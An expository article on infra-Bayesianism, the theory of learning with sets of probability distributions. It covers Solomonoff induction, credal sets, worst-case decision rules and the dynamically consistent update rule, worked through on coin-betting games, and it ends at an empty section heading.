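# Infra-Bayesianism: learning with sets of probability distributions when a pattern is only partly predictable

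## Predicting a sequence that no hypothesis fully describes

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian theory, a hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, so it must assign a probability to every event, even those the learner knows nothing about. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can fix some features of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's motive was AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, but the theory belongs to epistemology and learning theory.

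The central problem of infra-Bayesianism appears even in the simple task of guessing the next bit of a sequence. Suppose that every second bit is 0, while the bits in between come from a process too complicated for the learner to model. A good learner should learn to predict the zeros with confidence. Whether a Bayesian learner does so depends on the details of its hypotheses and how it combines them.

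### The Bayesian mixture

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes a predictor that, at each step, has seen a finite string of bits and assigns a probability to each possible value of the next one. When that bit appears, the predictor incurs a loss, usually the log loss −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. Assigning 1/2 to each value gives a loss of one bit whichever occurs. Assigning 0.99 to one value gives a loss of about 0.014 bits if that value occurs and about 6.6 bits if it doesn't. The probability assigned to a whole string x is the product of the probabilities assigned to its successive bits, so the total loss on x is −log₂ of that probability.

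A Bayesian mixture is a predictor built from a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, and so on, each with a prior weight, the weights summing to one. It gives the string x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

and its forecast for the next bit is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, each weighted by its current posterior probability. Take two hypotheses with weight 1/2 each, one on which every bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and one on which the bits are fair coin flips. The mixture starts by giving a 1 the probability 0.7. If a 1 appears, the first hypothesis rises to a posterior weight of 0.45/0.70, about 0.64, and the next forecast rises to about 0.76.

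How much does the learner lose by not knowing in advance which hypothesis to trust? For any hypothesis μ with prior weight w, the answer takes two lines:

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), because the sum contains that term and no term is negative;

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w), by taking logarithms.

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w) bits. With w = 1/1000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, the loss from predicting ten fair coin flips. The bound holds however long the sequence is and however it is generated.

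This guarantee is strong, but it covers only total loss. Sterkenburg points out that we can't expect a mixture to converge to the right forecasts on every sequence where one of its members does. But if some member has a finite total loss on an infinite sequence, the mixture's total loss is also finite, so its loss per bit must shrink to zero. The bound also compares the mixture only with hypotheses that forecast every bit, and much of the argument between the Bayesian and infra-Bayesian approaches is about this limit. We call a rule a sub-pattern if it predicts some positions and leaves the others open, such as "every second bit is 0". A sub-pattern does not assign a probability to a whole string, so there is no μ(x) to put into the inequality.

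The mixture has a stronger guarantee when one of the hypotheses, μ, is the true source of the data. If we average the inequality over sequences drawn from μ and apply Pinsker's inequality, which converts log loss into distance between probabilities, we find that the expected sum of the squared gaps between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most ln(1/w)/2. For w = 1/1000, that is about 3.5 over the whole infinite future. The expected number of times the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 345, and its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

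### Solomonoff's prior over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, including every computable hypothesis in the mixture. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the most direct form of the construction. It uses a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time and writes output as it goes, never erasing any. If the program's bits are fair coin flips, the Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

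M is also a Bayesian mixture. A random program may begin with a description of a particular way of generating sequences, in which case the remaining random bits supply that generator's randomness. A generator with a k-bit description is chosen with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, so shorter descriptions carry more weight, and by the two-line bound M's total loss exceeds the generator's by at most about k bits. Some programs stop producing output, so M's probabilities for a next bit of 0 and of 1 can add up to less than one. The normalised Solomonoff prior, Mnorm, rescales the two so that they sum to one.

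M is of interest mainly because of its convergence theorem. If a computable probability distribution generates the sequence, then with probability one M's forecasts converge to that distribution's probabilities. This includes deterministic sequences, so M learns to predict the binary digits of π from the preceding digits alone.

However, no algorithm can compute M's forecasts. Sterkenburg traces this obstacle to a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. This construction is an algorithm, so the sequence is computable, and the predictor loses at least one bit on it at every step.

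### When the true source is not on the list

A learning problem is realizable when the true source of the data is among the learner's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise. Both convergence results above need realizability. Without it, a mixture may still predict tolerably well, or it may keep making bad predictions indefinitely. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) gives an example of each. A learner assumes that the flips it sees come from a coin with a fixed unknown bias, and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it gives the next head a probability of (h+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which is wrong but is the best that any fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs that double in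 length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails. At the end of each long run, about two thirds of all flips so far have matched that run, so the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that won't occur at all in the next run. Its probability for heads keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3.

A longer list of hypotheses could fix that learner's problem, since doubling runs are easy to compute. On Kosoy's view, however, no list can make up for a shortage of computing power. A mixture has to compute the forecast of each hypothesis in order to average them, so it needs at least as much computation as the most demanding one. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) states that, in general, a forecaster is always more complex than every hypothesis in its class. A world that contains the learner, or other learners of the same size, is therefore too complex to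 be on the list. In Putnam's construction, the sharpest case, a process runs the learner and does the opposite of what it predicts, which takes slightly more computation than the learner has.

The same difficulty arises when two equals play a game. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game and each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself fall outside H. If Alice's strategy is in H but Bob's method of learning to play against H is not, Alice has ruled out the opponent she faces. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

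A reader of Gelb's post narrowed the complexity argument by observing that a learner need not evaluate its hypotheses to choose between them. Suppose a hidden function labels graphs with either the size of their largest clique (a group of points all joined to each other) or the size of their largest independent set (a group with no joins). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner that may pick the graphs can submit one in which every point is joined to every other, and the label immediately reveals which function is in use. A reply under the post accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, because it is implausible that a class of hypotheses could at once be possible to write down, feasible to learn and rich enough to contain an exact description of the universe. That is a reasonable judgement about practice, but not a theorem. The original argument still holds for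 mixtures, because they compute every member's forecast.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a second exception. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the behaviour of randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random in borderline cases, where a definite answer would produce a contradiction of Putnam's kind. One of the programs that use such an oracle predicts as well as a mixture over all of them, so this predictor lies in its own class. But no ordinary algorithm computes a reflective oracle. At best, an algorithm can produce guesses that eventually become right, without indicating when they have, so the device does not help a learner that has to run on a real machine.

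The traditional response to non-realizability is to require only that the learner do about as well in the long run as the best hypothesis on its list, not that it converge to the truth. Kosoy objects that such guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, whereas a Bayesian learner that has found the right hypothesis can trust its forecasts arbitrarily far ahead. Kosoy and Pathak also note that learners that act and earn rewards usually cannot achieve these guarantees from any reasonable amount of data. Kosoy instead looks for guarantees that are stronger than these but weaker than convergence to the truth. Even if the learner cannot describe the whole world, some of the world's features may be simple, and the learner can reasonably aim to capture those.

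### Hypotheses that are sets

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary. For a single coin flip, a distribution is just a number, the chance of heads, so every credal set is an interval. Using the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 means taking no view about where in that range the chance lies. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. It differs from believing that each chance in the range is equally likely, which would average out to a chance of exactly 0.5.

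An agent with such a belief chooses the policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) with the highest worst-case value, which is the policy's lowest expected reward over all distributions in the credal set. Suppose a bet on heads wins $1.20 if the coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails. If the chance of heads is p, the expected gain is 2.2p − 1, which runs from −$0.12 at p = 0.4 to $0.32 at p = 0.6. The bet's worst-case value is therefore −$0.12, and the agent declines because declining has a value of zero. An agent with the single probability 0.5 would expect to gain $0.10 and accept. The worst-case agent would also accept if the prize were more than $1.50.

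Worst-case values do not add up in the way that expectations do. A bet on tails at the same odds also has a worst-case value of −$0.12, because the chance of tails may be as low as 0.4. Each bet looks bad on its own, but an agent that holds both gains exactly $0.20 however the coin lands. The two worst cases assume different chances of tails, and the coin can have only one. An agent that judges by worst-case value therefore has to assess whole plans rather than individual bets.

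A credal hypothesis is a credal set, so it specifies the source only in part. One way to specify it is to give, for every history of past bits, an interval that must contain the probability that the next bit is 1. Kusum observes that the distributions over sequences that obey such limits always form a convex set, since the limits are linear inequalities. The rule "every second bit is 0" becomes the hypothesis with the interval [0, 0] at those positions and [0, 1] at all the others. Its members include distributions on which the free bits are fair coin flips, distributions on which they are the binary digits of π, and distributions on which no computer could produce them.

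In a 2021 interview on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't just put a prior over the members of the set and remain an ordinary Bayesian. She answered that a prior over distributions averages out to one distribution, which again makes a definite forecast for every bit, including the free ones. Since the agent has to be able to compute that forecast, it has in effect become certain that the free bits are simple, which may well be false. This is true of any Bayesian learner with bounded computing power, but the false certainty only sometimes spoils the forecasts of the predictable bits. Kusum recounts a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that M can fail to learn even a simple sub-pattern, while Mnorm learns all the computable deterministic ones.

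An infra-Bayesian agent holds a prior over several credal hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each. If its only belief were the set of all distributions, it would refuse every bet that it could lose. For example, an agent might give weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that it lies between 0.8 and 0.9. An even bet of $1 on heads has a worst-case value of −$0.20 under the first and $0.60 under the second. The weighted average is $0.20, so the agent accepts. If it had combined the two ranges into one set and assumed the worst across both, it would have valued the bet at −$0.20 and declined. The weights shift as evidence comes in, by an update rule that takes some care to get right. In the interview, Kosoy said the aim is that if the world lies inside one of the sets, the agent learns this and exploits it. The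 world may lie inside several sets at once, since "every second bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0" can both be true, whereas two different complete distributions cannot both be the source.

Regret measures how well a learner exploits a hypothesis. It is the shortfall between what the learner earns and what it could have earned had it known the true hypothesis. For a game of T rounds, Kosoy and Pathak define regret as T·V minus the learner's expected total reward, where V is the highest worst-case value that any single action has under the true credal hypothesis. Suppose that the chance of heads lies between 0.7 and 0.8 in every round and that the learner may place an even $1 bet on either side. Betting on heads has a worst-case value of $0.40, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is $400. A learner whose expected earnings are $370, because it loses some bets while learning which side to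 bet on, has a regret of $30. If the chance of heads is 0.8 in every round, a learner that always bets on heads has expected earnings of $600 and a regret of −$200.

The benchmark is thus an agent that knows the hypothesis but not which distribution nature will pick from it. This is easier to match than the best action in hindsight, which much of the literature on repeated choice uses instead, as Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge. The more informative the hypothesis, the stronger the guarantee. For a tight credal set, the guarantee comes close to the ordinary Bayesian one. For the set of all distributions, the benchmark is only the reward that the learner could have secured against an all-powerful adversary, which in most betting games is the reward for not betting.

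### Where the theory came from

Most of these ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Isaac Levi (1980) with helping to establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent beliefs, and Peter Walley (1991) with a standard foundation for reasoning about lower expectations, another name for worst-case values. Levi also coined the term "credal set". In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences, much as earlier theorists had derived expected-utility maximisation. Kosoy told Filan that she knew this literature only vaguely when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was connecting it to the theory of agents that learn by acting.

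Kosoy's 2017 paper on prediction calls credal hypotheses "incomplete models" and proves that, for any countable list of them, some forecaster converges to every model on the list that the source satisfies. In 2020 Appel set out to condense Kosoy's scattered posts on the subject into one short article. The mathematics did not work as planned, and five months later the two had a different and larger theory, which they published as a series of posts. They signed the first, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, as "Diffractor and Vanessa" (Diffractor is Appel's pen name). A note later added to the top of that post directs newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of the series, whose notation is out of date. Gelb's five-part introduction, from 2025, uses only credal sets until its last part.

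Diffractor and Vanessa had been unable to find a good rule for updating a set of possible environments after an observation. The obvious rule is to condition each distribution in the set separately, but an agent that follows it can abandon a plan halfway through, even though it had good reason to prefer that plan at the start.

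## A coin game that shows how to update a set of distributions

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrated the problem with a small game. A player watches a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward between 0 and 1. There are two possible reward rules. Under COPY, the player gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, the player gets 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, the player gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The player knows both rules but not which one applies, and has no probability for either.

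This belief is a credal set. Each member makes the coin fair and gives COPY some probability between 0 and 1, independent of how the coin lands. The expected reward of any plan is linear in that probability, so it is lowest when the probability is 0 or 1. We therefore only need to check each plan in two cases, one where COPY is certain and one where REVERSE HEADS is certain.

### A plan that the player abandons

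The player must decide what to say in each case, which gives four plans:

| On heads, say | On tails, say | Expected reward under COPY | Expected reward under REVERSE HEADS | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. Suppose the coin lands heads and the player conditions each distribution separately. Heads had probability 1/2 under both payoff rules, so the player learns nothing about which rule applies. Saying "heads" now earns 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. Both calls have a worst-case value of 0, so the player has no reason to prefer either, although in advance the plan to say "tails" after heads was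 worth 0.5 and the plan to say "heads" was worth 0.25.

Such a player lacks dynamic consistency, meaning that its choices after updating can differ from the best plan made in advance. With a tie, the player could still happen to make the planned call, but a reader of the original post proposed a variant that removes the tie. In this variant, REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" on heads. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, with a worst-case value of 0.5, and naming the side that the coin shows is now worth 0.3. After heads, however, separate conditioning gives "heads" a worst-case value of 0.1 and "tails" a value of 0, so the player switches to "heads" and follows the plan worth 0.3.

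Randomising does not fix separate conditioning. In the original game, a player who always says "tails" on tails, and says "heads" on heads with probability 1/4, expects 0.625 under either payoff rule, which is better than any plan in the table. Once the coin has landed heads, separate conditioning recommends saying "heads" with probability 1/2, which lowers the worst-case value of the whole plan to 0.5. Diffractor and Vanessa allow only deterministic plans. In their theory, an agent that wants to randomise must use a random number generator in the environment, because a real generator may be biased, or another agent may be able to read it.

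The reader used the variant to argue for switching, on the grounds that once the coin has landed heads, the player has no reason to care what it would have earned on tails. Kosoy replied that one could raise the same objection to ordinary Bayesians, whose priors are subjective and who still tie their later beliefs to their earlier ones. She wants dynamic consistency because the guarantees of learning theory, such as bounds on regret, are made from the standpoint of the prior. She allowed that an earlier self may sometimes trust a later self's reasoning more than its own. Her defence is good for someone who designs a learner and wants it to carry out the design, but it gives a player who has already seen heads, and has no stake in what would have happened otherwise, less reason not to switch.

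### Keeping the value of the other branch

Separate conditioning leaves out what the plan would have earned on tails. Under COPY, saying "tails" on tails earns 1 with probability 1/2, which adds 0.5 to the plan's expected reward. Under REVERSE HEADS it adds only 0.25. These are the plan's off-history values, the expected rewards from histories that the observation has ruled out. Because this value is lower under REVERSE HEADS, the player has more reason to guard against that case, which it does by calling "tails".

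Diffractor and Vanessa therefore attach this number to each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number that is at least zero. A measure gives a weight to each outcome, as a probability distribution does, but its weights need not add up to one. If f is the reward in each remaining outcome, the value of the pair is

m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its outcome. The "a" stands for "affine", the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant.

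When the coin lands heads, COPY becomes a measure with total weight 0.5 and b = 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS becomes a measure with total weight 0.5 and b = 0.25. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 under COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, so its worst-case value is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so its worst-case value is 0.5. These values match the first two rows of the table, so the player says "tails", as it planned.

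The total weight of the measure also matters, though not in the coin game, because both payoff rules gave heads the same probability. Suppose distribution A gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. Conditioning each distribution separately gives them equal weight afterwards, even though A gave the observation fifty times the probability that B did. Leaving the weights at 0.5 and 0.01 preserves this difference, but without the off-history values it makes matters worse, because the rewards under B are multiplied by 0.01. B then nearly always supplies the lowest value, so the worse predictor determines the choice.

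An example shows how the two parts work together. The agent chooses between option X, which pays 0.2 under A and 1 under B, and option Y, which pays 0.8 under A and 0 under B. With separate conditioning, the agent chooses X, because its worst case is 0.2 and Y's is 0. With the weights alone, it still chooses X, because the worst cases are 0.01 for X and 0 for Y. Suppose the agent would have earned 0.5 had the observation gone the other way. The off-history value is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 under B. Adding this to the weighted payoffs makes X worth 0.35 under A and 0.505 under B, and Y worth 0.65 under A and 0.495 under B. The agent now chooses Y, because its worst case is 0.495 and X's is 0.35. This is the choice it would have planned before the observation.

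*Elementary Infrabayesianism*, an informal introduction, reports a puzzling result from applying the update to two guesses about where a phone lies in a dark room. When the off-history value is not zero, the guess that predicted the evidence badly ends up with the larger numbers. A distribution that predicted badly tends to have a large b, because most of its probability lay on what didn't happen. But in a worst-case calculation, a large b makes a distribution less likely to supply the lowest value. In the coin game's choice between X and Y, the off-history values raise B's worth and so give A more influence over the decision. This counts against the post's interpretation of its result as a cautious strategy that drops everything it has learned at the first sign of trouble.

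### The update formula

An infradistribution, the general form of an infra-Bayesian belief, is a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions. Its worst-case value for a reward function f, written E(f), is the lowest value of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in the set. The set must be nonempty, closed and convex. It must also include every pair that can be added without changing any worst-case value, so that two sets with the same worst-case values count as one belief. A constant reward of 0 must have value 0, a constant reward of 1 must have value 1, and small changes in the rewards must change the value only slightly. In the full theory, the set also contains pairs whose measures are partly negative, with a b large enough to compensate. These pairs simplify the proofs, and the agent can ignore them when it calculates a worst-case value.

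A credal set is the special case in which every pair that matters has a total weight of 1 and b = 0. After an observation, the belief usually loses this form, so the theory needs the larger class.

Let L be the observed event. Write [f, g] for the reward function that pays f if L occurs and g if it does not, where g is what the agent's plan would have earned outside L. The value of f after the update is

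(E[f, g] − E[0, g]) / (E[1, g] − E[0, g]).

The same update acts on the a-measures in three steps. It restricts each measure to L, adds the reward that the measure would have earned outside L to b, and then shifts and rescales all the pairs together. Written out, each pair (m, b) becomes

(1/P) × (m restricted to L, b + m(g outside L) − E[0, g]), where P = E[1, g] − E[0, g].

In the coin game, L is heads, and g is 1 under COPY and 0.5 under REVERSE HEADS. E[0, g] is the lower of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.25. E[1, g] is the lower of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25, which is 0.75. So P is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. After the update, both hypotheses are measures of total weight 1, with b = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5 for COPY and b = 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, so its worst-case value is 0. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS,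 so its worst-case value is 0.5. Rescaling the unscaled values of 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails" gives the same results, since (0.25 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0 and (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5.

Dynamic consistency follows from the formula. When the agent compares choices of f, only the term E[f, g] changes. This term is the value the agent assigns at the start to a plan that earns f if L occurs and g otherwise. The update subtracts a constant from it and divides by a positive number, so the agent ranks the choices the same way before and after the update.

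If the belief is a single probability distribution μ, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. Expectations under a single distribution are additive, so the contribution from g cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. This leaves μ(f within L)/μ(L), the usual conditional expectation. An ordinary Bayesian can therefore ignore what would have happened if L had not occurred. With a set of distributions, the cancellation can fail because different distributions may give the lowest values for [f, g] and [0, g].

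The number P plays the same role as the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. It is the difference in worst-case value between earning everything within L and earning nothing there. If P is zero, nothing the agent does after the observation can affect its worst-case value, and the update fails, just as ordinary conditioning fails on an event of probability zero.

### Weighing several credal hypotheses

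An agent with several credal hypotheses values a plan at the weighted average of its worst-case values under each. Putting this average into the update formula gives an analogue of Bayes' theorem. The agent updates each hypothesis by itself and multiplies its weight by its own P, and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

new weight of hypothesis i = wᵢPᵢ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …).

For a hypothesis that is a single distribution, P is just the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' theorem. For a larger credal set, P also depends on g. Suppose that the agent would have earned the same amount c in every history outside L, and that the set gives L a probability between p_low and p_high. Then E[1, c] is the lowest possible value of p + c(1 − p), which is c + (1 − c)·p_low, and E[0, c] is the lowest possible value of c(1 − p), which is c − c·p_high. Subtracting gives

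P = (1 − c)·p_low + c·p_high.

The agent thus uses the lower probability of the observation if it would otherwise have earned nothing (c = 0), and the upper probability if it would otherwise have earned the maximum (c = 1). The previous section had two equally weighted hypotheses, one with a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 to 0.9 chance. After a head, their weights become 1/3 and 2/3 if c = 0, but 0.4 and 0.6 if c = 1.

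The effect is much larger for a hypothesis that leaves some bits unconstrained. Let S be the credal hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, and let F be the hypothesis that all bits are fair coin flips. Each starts with weight 1/2. If a 1 appears at an even place, P is 0 for S because every distribution in S assigns that outcome probability 0, and S is permanently ruled out. If a 0 appears there, P is 1 for S and 1/2 for F, and S's weight rises to 2/3.

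At an odd place, the distributions in S give the observed bit every probability from 0 to 1, so P is c. If c = 1, the weight of S rises to 2/3, even though S makes no prediction about the bit. If c = 1/2, the weights don't change. If c = 0, the agent drops S whichever bit it sees.

The weight on S describes what S implies for the agent's decisions, not how well S fits the data, so an agent can drop S over a bit that S leaves open. Suppose the player sees the first bit, calls the second, and earns 1 for a correct call. The first bit is 1. If the player would have called 0 after a first bit of 0, it would have earned 1 in that case under S. S then keeps its influence, and the player calls 0 now. But suppose the player had planned to call 1 after a first bit of 0. The worst case under S is then that the first bit is 0 and the player earns nothing, however well it would have called after a 1.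 Neither S nor F now gives the player a reason to prefer one call, so it is indifferent. The best plan is to call 0 in both cases, which avoids this problem, but an agent that updates consistently on a bad plan keeps that plan's faults.

In the same way, hypotheses under which the agent's choices make no difference have no effect on its decisions. Appel considered an agent that gives 95% probability to an ordinary gambling game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all could happen, including a meteor strike. Every plan has the same terrible worst case under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis lowers the value of all plans equally, and the agent plays as if the first were certain. This answers a common worry that worst-case reasoners would think only about disasters. However, if a precaution would improve the worst case, the disaster hypothesis does affect the choice, in proportion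 to its probability and to how much the precaution helps.

### Other ways to update a set

Statisticians and economists had proposed several rules for updating a set of distributions long before 2020, including Peter Walley's generalised Bayes rule. When every distribution in the set gives the observation a positive probability, Walley's rule amounts to conditioning each one separately, so it produces the tie in the coin game.

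Walley's rule is closely related to the update formula. It defines the value of f after the observation as the number x for which [f, x] is worth exactly x in advance. The reward outside the event is thus set equal to the value the agent is trying to find, so it differs between options. In the variant of the coin game, the rule in effect compares saying "heads" when tails would have paid 0.1 with saying "tails" when tails would have paid nothing. Tails would have paid neither amount, and no single plan corresponds to the comparison.

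*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives separate conditioning from axioms about preferences. It starts from an older idea of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an agent decides which of two options to prefer after an event by comparing two plans made in advance. Each plan gives one of the options if the event occurs, and both give the same third option, h, if it does not. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that the choice of h not affect which plan the agent prefers. An agent that judges plans by their worst-case value violates this principle, so it has to choose a particular h. In the infra-Bayesian update, g serves as h, and the agent's actual plan determines g.

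In 2020 Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy counted their dynamically consistent update among the theory's main innovations. Kosoy later wrote that Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) already contained an equivalent rule, expressed with rankings of actions instead of a-measures. Gilboa and Schmeidler are better known for their maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. That rule also leaves the coin game tied, because COPY and REVERSE HEADS gave heads the same probability. Kosoy's remark fits the paper's wider family of Bayesian update rules, each of which fixes one option outside the event.

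*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) points out that both separate conditioning and maximum likelihood have trouble when the agent starts from complete ignorance. Suppose a coin has a fixed bias that could be anything. Under separate conditioning, the chance of another head after a hundred heads in a row could still be anywhere from just above 0 to 1, since even a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred could have produced them. Under maximum likelihood, a single head makes the agent certain that the coin always lands heads.

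The infra-Bayesian update does better than conditioning each distribution separately in the following game. A player sees one flip of this coin and calls the next, earning 1 for a correct call. If p is the chance of heads, repeating the first result succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. Every other deterministic plan has a worst-case value of 0. After a head, separate conditioning gives both calls a worst-case value of 0, because p may be close to 0 or equal to 1. The infra-Bayesian update also counts the off-history value (1 − p)², which comes from calling tails correctly after a first tail. Calling heads then has a worst-case value of 1/2. Calling tails is worth p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², or 1 − p, which has a worst case of 0, so the player calls heads.

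Separate conditioning can also turn a precise belief into a vague one. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the agent observes. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and says only whether the two match. If q is the second coin's chance of heads, the chance that the fair coin shows heads is q given a match and 1 − q given a mismatch. The fair coin's chance of heads was exactly 1/2 before the friend spoke, but afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 1.

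Consider the bet from the previous section, which wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Its expected gain on the fair coin is $0.10, so the agent would accept it. After hearing either report, an agent that conditions separately faces a worst case of −$1 and declines, so it would pay up to $0.10 not to hear the report. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a familiar result for ordinary Bayesians, that free information is worth having before a decision.

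An agent that keeps track of off-history value has no such reason to avoid the report. Its best plan is to accept after either report, which has an expected gain of $0.10 whatever q is. If the friend reports a match, declining would leave the agent with a plan that bets only after a mismatch. In the worst case for that plan, the second coin always lands heads, so a mismatch always means tails and the expected loss is $0.50. The agent therefore keeps to its original plan and accepts.

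In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept separate conditioning and restricted the sets to which agents may apply it. A set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the observations from one member with the probabilities of what follows each observation from any member, possibly a different one for each observation, always gives a distribution that is also in the set. With a rectangular set, separate conditioning is dynamically consistent, because the worst case after one observation doesn't limit the worst case after another.

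The credal set in the coin game is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding distributions on which COPY applies if the coin lands heads and REVERSE HEADS applies if it lands tails, and the other way round. Always saying "tails" can then earn 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails, for a worst-case value of 0.25, the same as naming the side that the coin shows. The two policies are now tied both in advance and after heads. But the player no longer knows that the same payoff rule applies on both sides of the coin, which halves the value it can guarantee. In the dilation example the loss is greater. The enlarged set contains a distribution on which the fair coin always lands tails, so the agent no longer knows that the coin is fair. Rectangular sets are reasonable when nature can make a fresh choice at each step, but they discard information that the infra-Bayesian update would keep when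 one unknown fact governs several steps.

### A belief that depends on the plan

A drawback of the infra-Bayesian update is that the agent's belief no longer describes only the world, but also depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation. In the coin game, the off-history values of 0.5 and 0.25 assume that the player would have said "tails" on tails. If it would have said "heads" instead, they become 0 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" on heads is then worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75. "Heads" is now the better call because its worst-case value is 0.25, compared with 0 for "tails". Two players with the same prior who both see heads should therefore make different calls if they would have made different calls on tails.

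An infra-Bayesian's updated belief contains amounts of its own reward, so someone who values the outcomes differently has to return to the prior and update again, whereas they could use an ordinary Bayesian's posterior as it stands. Finding g can also take a lot of computation, since the agent has to work out how much reward its plan would have received, under each distribution, in histories it will never see. If the agent has already found its best plan in full, it could follow that plan without updating at all.

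Kosoy has doubted that the theory's learning guarantees depend on such a rule. She wrote that a good update rule is welcome, but "in practice it seems more important to have nice learning algorithms". She expects practical algorithms to use simpler rules. She suspects that in environments where an agent can always get from any state to any other, it could forget everything except its current state and lose little expected reward.

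## Even bits fixed, odd bits arbitrary: what the Solomonoff prior does

Infra-Bayesianism is worth using only if it solves a problem that ordinary Bayesian learners have. The usual example is a sequence in which every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are uncomputable. People who introduce infra-Bayesianism often claim that even a learner using the Solomonoff prior cannot learn to predict the zeros.

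If the odd bits are fair coin flips, they are uncomputable with probability one, meaning that no program prints them. But a simple computable distribution still generates the whole sequence, so the ordinary convergence theorem guarantees that M learns to predict the zeros. The difficulty arises only when no computable distribution generates the odd bits, for instance when an adversary with unlimited computing power picks each one after seeing M's forecasts.

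*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that many practical problems have this form. A learner that recognises handwriting sees an image, guesses the character and then sees the correct label. A fairly simple rule may connect images to labels, but there is no reason to expect the images to follow a simple distribution, or even a computable one. The labels correspond to the even bits and the images to the odd bits.

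### The sceptic's reply

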